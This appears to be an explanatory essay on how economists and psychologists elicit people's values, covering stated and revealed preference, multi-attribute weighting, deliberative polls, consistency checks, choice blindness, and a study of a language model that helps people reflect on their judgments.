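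If the effect is real, it matters whenever a government uses people's choices to value something it will impose on them. A man may donate $50 to restore a wetland partly because he enjoys giving. If the government restores it with tax money instead, he gets the wetland without that pleasure, so his donation overstates what the policy is worth to him. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, similarly argue that revealed preference has fundamental problems when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. They propose measuring well-being by combining people's choices with their own reports of how they feel.

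Carson and Groves want respondents to believe that their answers may affect the decision, because otherwise they have no incentive to be truthful. But respondents who believe this may feel responsible for the result, so Comerford and Lades want them to believe that their answers cannot affect it. No question can meet both conditions. Comerford and Lades recommend whichever method is less biased in a given case, but say that researchers do not yet know when that would be the hypothetical question.

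They may also separate the rankings too sharply. Some of the workers who chose 50 cents may have wanted to treat a stranger well, whether or not it made them feel good. A question about satisfaction doesn't measure that motive, so a government that asked only about satisfaction would miss part of what its citizens want.

### Using each kind of evidence to correct the other

Researchers can use what people say to check what they choose, and the reverse, when the two go wrong for different reasons. Asking the two roofers how dangerous they thought the work was would reveal that Ben had misjudged the risk, which his choice of job could never show. Questions can also expose inconsistent choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* reports a survey in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers then showed them which of their choices conflicted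 with standard rules of rational choice and let them reconsider. On average, their new choices were more consistent with almost all of the rules.

Economists can also combine the two kinds of evidence in a single calculation, called joint estimation. The basic idea is to use real behaviour for what people have experienced and survey answers for what they have not. Whitehead, who has worked on such methods, describes a fairly large literature on it.

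Suppose a state wants to know how much anglers would value cleaning up a lake. Those who spend $20 on each visit make 6 trips a year, and those who live further away and spend $40 make 4, so each extra $10 reduces the number of trips by one. But nobody has fished in the clean lake, so the state can't tell from these figures how many more trips people would make to it. It surveys the anglers, asking how many trips they would make next year if the lake stayed as it is, and how many if it were clean.

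| Cost of a trip | Actual trips | Stated trips, lake as it is | Stated trips, clean lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| $40 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

If conditions have not changed, the anglers are overstating their trips to the present lake by one a year. An economist who compared the 10 trips they stated for the cleaned-up lake with the 6 they actually take now would attribute 4 extra trips to the clean-up. Comparing the two stated figures, 10 and 7, gives 3 extra trips. Adding those to the 6 actual trips gives a better forecast of 9 for the nearer anglers.

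We can also work out the price from the actual trips. Since each extra $10 reduces the number of trips by one, the nearer anglers would stop coming at $80. Their gain from the lake, beyond what they spend, is the area of a triangle, or half the number of trips multiplied by the difference between $80 and the $20 they pay per trip. With a clean lake and 9 trips, they would stop coming at $110.

Lake as it is: ½ × 6 × ($80 − $20) = $180 a year

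Clean lake: ½ × 9 × ($110 − $20) = $405 a year

The clean-up is therefore worth $225 a year to each of these anglers. The uncorrected forecast of 10 trips would have given a value of $320.

The correction assumes that people exaggerate as much about the clean lake as about the present one. If they are more optimistic about the clean lake, which they have never seen, $225 is still too high. The economist can check this by counting trips after the clean-up. The calculation also leaves out passive use value, because people who never visit the lake make no trips to compare with their answers.

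## Can careful questioning produce answers worth trusting?

Anyone who wants to learn what a lake is worth to people who never visit it has to find a better way to ask them. If people construct their preferences while they answer, one solution is to help them construct those preferences well.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare a good survey designer to an architect, who helps respondents build their values, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers values that already exist. They think people have strong feelings about nature but don't think of those feelings in dollars. In a 1979 experiment, people judged how serious a loss to society one death was from each of 34 causes. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000, and another with a loss of $10,000. The two groups gave almost the same multiples. A death caused by alcohol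 averaged 0.91 times the larger sum and 0.89 times the smaller one, or $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. People knew which deaths seemed worse, but the dollar values came almost entirely from the researchers' starting figure.

### Building a value in pieces

Gregory and colleagues therefore propose asking about the parts of an outcome before anyone mentions a total price. Their method comes from multi-attribute utility theory, a set of rules for scoring options that differ in several ways.

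Suppose a town with a polluted lake can afford either a water treatment plant or a restored marsh. An analyst asks small groups of residents what matters to them, and they settle on three objectives: days fit for swimming, native fish species, and fishing jobs. Experts then predict what each option would achieve. Residents only need to know how much they care about those results and don't need to understand how a marsh filters water.

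For each objective, the analyst sets the worst and best plausible results and scores them 0 and 100. Here the lake could have 0 to 100 swimming days a year and 10 to 20 species, and the town could keep 0 to 50 jobs. To keep the example simple, each objective's score rises evenly from worst to best.

One resident then says that going from 10 species to 20 matters twice as much to her as going from 0 swimming days to 100, and that the swimming days matter three times as much as the 50 jobs. The species should therefore matter six times as much as the jobs. If the analyst asks her to compare those two and she says "four times", her answers conflict and she has to reconsider them. If she settles on six, her weights are 0.6 for species, 0.3 for swimming days and 0.1 for jobs.

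| Objective | Weight | Treatment plant | Restored marsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 0.6 | 12 species (score 20) | 18 species (score 80) |
| Swimming days | 0.3 | 90 days (score 90) | 40 days (score 40) |
| Fishing jobs | 0.1 | 20 jobs (score 40) | 30 jobs (score 60) |

Treatment plant: 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 43

Restored marsh: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 66

The analyst then checks how much the weights would have to change to reverse this result. If jobs stay at 0.1, the treatment plant wins only when swimming has a weight above about 0.51, which leaves less than 0.39 for fish. So the resident only needs to be sure that the extra species matter more to her than the extra swimming days, even if she is unsure that 0.6 is right.

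A court setting damages needs a dollar figure, which is harder to produce. The method gets one by finding something with both a score and a price. Suppose losing all 50 jobs would cost the town $2 million. The jobs are worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so each point is worth $200,000 and the marsh's lead of 23 points is worth $4.6 million. But if the resident had given jobs a weight of only 0.05 and kept the other two weights in proportion, the marsh's lead would be worth about $9.3 million. Because halving the weight on jobs roughly doubles the total, Gregory and colleagues recommend converting points to dollars in several places and comparing the results.

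They expect the method to avoid several problems with willingness to pay. In one survey about air quality, 35 percent of people named no sum or offered zero, even though their other answers showed that they valued cleaner air. Asking people how valuable something is, without asking them to pay, removes one reason to refuse. The method should also make people more sensitive to quantity, because they score 2,000 dead fish and 4,000 dead fish separately. That is probably right, but people who see the two numbers side by side may also infer that their scores should differ.

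People can also fail to adjust the weight they give an outcome to how much the options differ. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes an experiment in which people choosing a job weighed holidays against a salary that always ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Doubling the range of holidays, from 10 to 20 days to 5 to 25 days, should have doubled their weight, but it did not increase the weight at all. People did better when they directly compared the difference in holidays with the difference in salary, for instance by judging how many times larger one was than the other. A resident who just says that fish matter most may give them the same weight whether the plans differ by ten species or by one.

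The method also depends on fewer than 100 people, whom the analyst picks to represent different interests. Someone who speaks for the fishing industry has a reason to exaggerate the weight they give to jobs if they expect their answers to affect the decision.

### When the calculation disagrees with instinct

Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, describe two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy in West Germany. Selected members of the public gave the values, and experts assessed the facts. The participants' intuitive judgements often conflicted with the results calculated from their own weights. They were eager to resolve these conflicts, did so during the forum, and moved towards more moderate policies.

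A conflict of this kind can teach a person something about what he wants, whichever side turns out to be wrong. Suppose a man dislikes nuclear power, but the weights he gave his concerns rank it first. He may realise that he left out his distrust of the people who would run the plants, and add it to the list. Or he may notice that his dislike of nuclear power had made him forget about smoke from coal.

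The move towards moderation is harder to interpret. People who had considered only one or two objectives might well become more moderate after considering the rest. But someone whose two answers conflict may also just pick something in between because an analyst is waiting for her to reconcile them. Keeney and colleagues found the forums expensive and slow, and thought them better suited to small groups of opinion leaders and interested parties than to large samples of the public.

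### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, try to combine careful thought with a representative sample. Organisers usually survey a random sample of the public and send them briefing papers that people with opposing views have checked. The participants then meet for a few days to discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they answer the survey again.

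In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. Before it, 79 percent of the Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40 percent did. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 percent to 21 percent. The organisers surveyed a control group who did not attend, so news events are unlikely to have caused such large changes.

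In 2024 Fishkin and his colleagues reported that about a year after the weekend, participants still differed from the control group in both their voting intentions and their votes. The researchers attributed this to greater engagement with politics. So the weekend seems to have had a lasting effect, but participants could have stayed engaged while returning to their old views on immigration.

A common objection is that the organisers can steer opinion, because they choose the proposals, the experts and the facts in the briefing papers. If the papers include a page on the cost of bonds for newborns and a line on the benefits, support may fall even if the moderators are fair. Asking both sides to check the papers should catch obvious bias, but not an assumption they share. Moderators can also influence a discussion by choosing which remarks to follow up. Organisers could test the influence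 of the papers by randomly giving groups different versions, each acceptable to both sides, and checking whether the groups reach similar opinions.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Careful questioning can also help one person at a time. Baron asked 58 people to compare health problems in sets of three, such as a splint on the index finger, the hand or the arm. Suppose someone says the finger splint is 50 percent as bad as the hand splint, and the hand splint is 50 percent as bad as the arm splint. The finger splint should then be 25 percent as bad as the arm splint, but people tend to give a higher figure, such as 40 percent.

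People first answered these questions one at a time, in random order. They later answered the three questions in each set again, this time seeing them together. For half of these sets, the screen also showed a consistent group of suggested answers, which people could ignore. When people answered by trading off time, the typical mismatch was a factor of 2.8 at first. It fell to just under 2 when they saw the questions together, and to about 1.5 when they also saw the suggested answers. More than half of the improvement came without suggested answers, though practice may also have helped.

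But the woman could make her answers consistent in many ways. She could lower her 40 to 25, or keep the 40 and raise both of her other answers to 63. Baron's suggestions spread the correction over all three answers, which would give her 58, 58 and 34. Any of these would pass the check, but depending on which she chose, the finger splint would be anywhere from 25 to 40 percent as bad as the arm splint.

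In another of Baron's experiments, 63 people had to make their answers consistent but could choose how. They compared side effects of cancer treatment, such as nausea and fatigue, and at first paid too little attention to how likely the side effects were or how long they lasted. People changed their answers more when the required change reduced this mistake than when it increased the mistake. This suggests that they had some sense of which answers were wrong and were not just clicking until the computer let them continue.

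### Challenging values that people refuse to trade

Some people will not weigh an objective against anything else, like the respondents in Ghana and Kenya who chose saving a child over any amount of cash. Psychologists call such objectives protected values. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner suspected that many of them are hasty generalisations. Someone who has not thought of a cure for malaria, for example, may say that no benefit could justify destroying a pristine rainforest.

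In one experiment, 63 people read about eight harmful actions, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and said whether a large enough benefit could make each one acceptable. Some then had to try to think of such a benefit for four of the actions. The share of answers that ruled out any trade fell from 48 to 34 percent for those four actions and barely changed for the other four, from 46 to 47 percent.

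If people had simply concluded that the researchers wanted fewer refusals, they should have refused less often for all eight actions. Refusals did not change for the four actions they did not have to reconsider, which suggests that thinking of particular exceptions made the difference. But the instructions said people might be able to imagine a sufficient benefit if they tried, so the pressure was greatest for the ones they did. A fairer test would also have asked people who were willing to trade to think of reasons why they never should.

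Many protected values also withstood the challenge. Among everyone who received it, there were 51 cases in which a person had originally ruled out any trade. The person changed her answer in 17 cases, thought of an exception but still ruled out the action in 16, and offered no exception in 18. More than half of the people who changed their answers had thought of a trade between things of the same kind, such as sacrificing some species to save others. That doesn't mean they would accept money for a species, which is the kind of trade that matters in a contingent valuation survey.

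Baron and Leshner also found that people were less likely to treat a value as protected when the harm was small or improbable. A person who says she would never risk a life for money may cross a busy road to collect a prize. Someone questioning her can learn something from this about how she weighs life against money, if she agrees that a small risk of death and a certain death involve the same value.

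### Talking it through with a machine

Helping people reflect usually takes a trained interviewer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested whether a language model could do it in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a simulated character collect apples in an orchard where other characters owned parts of the land, and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. The model guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others they might consider, and asked whether these mattered. People could then revise their explanations.

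A second model used the conversation to predict how the person would judge new scenes. It scored 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version that had people's explanations but no reflective conversation. Respectful and disrespectful scenes count equally in the score, so guessing would get 50 percent. In a second study, nine people judged whom a driverless car should spare, and the model scored 65 percent with the reflective conversation and 53 percent without it.

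Participants judged the test scenes after the conversation, so these results don't show whether it uncovered their existing views or changed them. Several participants said the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. If a man first thought about litter because the model mentioned it, and then judged the scenes partly by who picked up litter, the model would predict his judgments better because it had influenced them. To separate the two effects, researchers could have people judge scenes both before and after the conversation, and randomly vary which features the model suggests.

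Plain examples may work just as well when there are enough of them. In the driverless car study, a simple statistical model that learned from 30 of a person's judgements was right 79 percent of the time. For the apple scenes, where people's ideas of respect differed more, the same approach was right only 59 percent of the time.

### Hundreds of small choices

Researchers can ask many narrow questions and look for a pattern, rather than help people think. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected over a million choices from 3,358 American online workers about 126 aspects of well-being, from children's health to status. Each person rated their current level of an aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as a rise from 58 to 62 in their family's happiness and a rise from 40 to 45 in how much others honour their culture and traditions.

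This method makes people weigh one aspect against another. Let M be the value of one more point of an aspect and d the number of points on offer. A person who answers without error chooses aspect A over aspect B when

M(A) × d(A) > M(B) × d(B)

If a respondent prefers 2 more points of family happiness to 5 more points of honour for her culture, a point of family happiness must be worth more than 2.5 times as much to her as a point of honour. Offering her many such choices with different numbers narrows down the ratio.

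The published estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who completed the most questions, or about 640 each. Aspects related to family, money and health ranked highest. Parents valued a point of their children's health 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction, which researchers often use to sum up how well someone's life is going, was worth only about twice the average.

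Benjamin and colleagues checked the results in several ways:

- They asked people directly how important each aspect was, how eager they were for more of it, and how much they would give up to get it. Average answers correlated with the estimates at 0.84, 0.87 and 0.93.
- A point might mean more for one aspect than another, so they recalculated the values using how widely people's ratings varied. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.992.
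- They asked whether someone might hide how much she wanted an aspect to avoid looking bad. This accounted for 15 percent of the variation in the estimates, and removing it left the ranking largely the same.

These are good signs, because changing the form of the question often reverses people's preferences. But every check compares what people say with something else they say. The correlations also concern averages over many people, so they don't show that the method can identify what any one person wants. In another summary of the study, Benjamin and colleagues give estimates ranging from ones that take people's answers at face value to ones that may correct too much for the wish to look good. They conclude that family, money and health matter most, but not necessarily in that order.

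The list may also have influenced the answers. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a survey that asked people what was most important in their lives. When preparing their children for life was on a list, 61.5 percent chose it, but only 4.6 percent said something similar when they answered in their own words. This shows how much a list can change people's answers, even on a subject they know well. It doesn't prove that the list exaggerated how much they cared, because the people who answered freely may not have thought of their children, or may have thought them too obvious to mention.

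People who answer 640 questions can also develop habits for answering them that they don't use in the rest of their lives. In the kidney study, many of the more stable participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. Someone tired of comparing aspects may similarly start picking whichever option mentions her family. Her choices will then be very consistent, and Benjamin and colleagues' model gives more weight to people who answer consistently. Researchers could check for this by testing whether each person's early or late choices better predict her answers to a different kind of question.

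### When the explanation comes after the choice

Most of these methods ask people to think about their reasons. To test whether giving good reasons for an answer shows that a person meant it, Johansson and colleagues secretly gave people the opposite of what they had chosen.

In the original experiment, people saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In some trials he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they explained a choice they had not made. Some said they had liked the woman's earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none. The researchers found very few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. They call the effect choice blindness.

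Researchers set up a stall in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and then tried their favourite again. The jars had a hidden compartment that let them switch the contents. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

The switch also affected people's later choices. When they saw the same pairs of faces again, they repeated their original choice 93 percent of the time if there had been no switch, but only 56 percent of the time if the experimenter had swapped the photographs.

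Earlier experiments that seemed to show that choosing something makes people like it more had a statistical flaw. Researchers asked people to rate several objects, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate them all again. They often excluded anyone who chose the object she had rated lower. That removed many people who only weakly preferred the higher-rated object, so the remaining group would have favoured the chosen object more strongly in the second ratings even if choosing had no effect. The photograph experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face the person believes she chose.

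These results show that a person can explain an answer fluently and stick to it later, even though the preference came from somebody else. A participant in a public value forum who defends her final weights may also be defending preferences that came from somebody else. The results don't show that an asker could talk people into anything, because most people care much less about a stranger's face than about their children's health, and over half of the later choices still matched the original ones.

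### Telling clarification from manipulation

Gregory and colleagues admit that their method, like every other, affects the values it measures. Since there is no true figure to compare the result with, they propose judging the procedure by five criteria. It should:

- cover all the kinds of value at stake, such as beauty, wildlife and jobs;
- give people as little reason as possible to refuse to answer;
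- leave out considerations that the law or ethics makes irrelevant, such as how much people dislike the company that caused a spill;
- let experts supply the facts and the public supply the values;
- ask the question that the decision actually depends on.

A biased analyst could meet all these sensible conditions and still nudge people towards the weights he prefers. Gregory and colleagues' other safeguard is a full record of the process, which lets outsiders see what people considered and when they changed their minds. Anyone who read an honest record of the face experiment would see that the experimenter had swapped the photographs. A record is less likely to reveal an analyst's tone of voice, or an objective that nobody thought to mention.

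Decision analysts also look at which answers change. Baron quotes Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who found that people usually feel "fuzzier" about some answers than others, and can become consistent without contradicting anything they feel strongly about. This suggests asking people how sure they are of each answer before helping them. If the help mainly changes answers they were unsure of, it is probably filling gaps in their preferences. If it overturns their firmest answers, the asker should find out why, because people may have learned an important fact or only given in.

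Baron and Leshner treat values as standards that a person endorses after reflection. An interviewer can test whether an answer reflects such a value by showing the person her original answer, explaining how the questions may have influenced her, and asking which answer she stands by. Ideally, a different interviewer would do this some weeks later. But even sincere endorsement isn't conclusive, because people in the face experiment came to prefer faces they had rejected.

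A stronger test would be for the town to randomly assign residents to two analysts, one who starts the discussion with fish and one who starts with jobs. If both groups finish with similar weights, the residents' own values probably had more influence than the analysts did. If one group gives fish a weight of 0.6 and the other gives them 0.3, the town shouldn't report either figure as what residents want, even if every resident is happy with their answer. It could still check whether the marsh plan from the example wins under both sets of weights.
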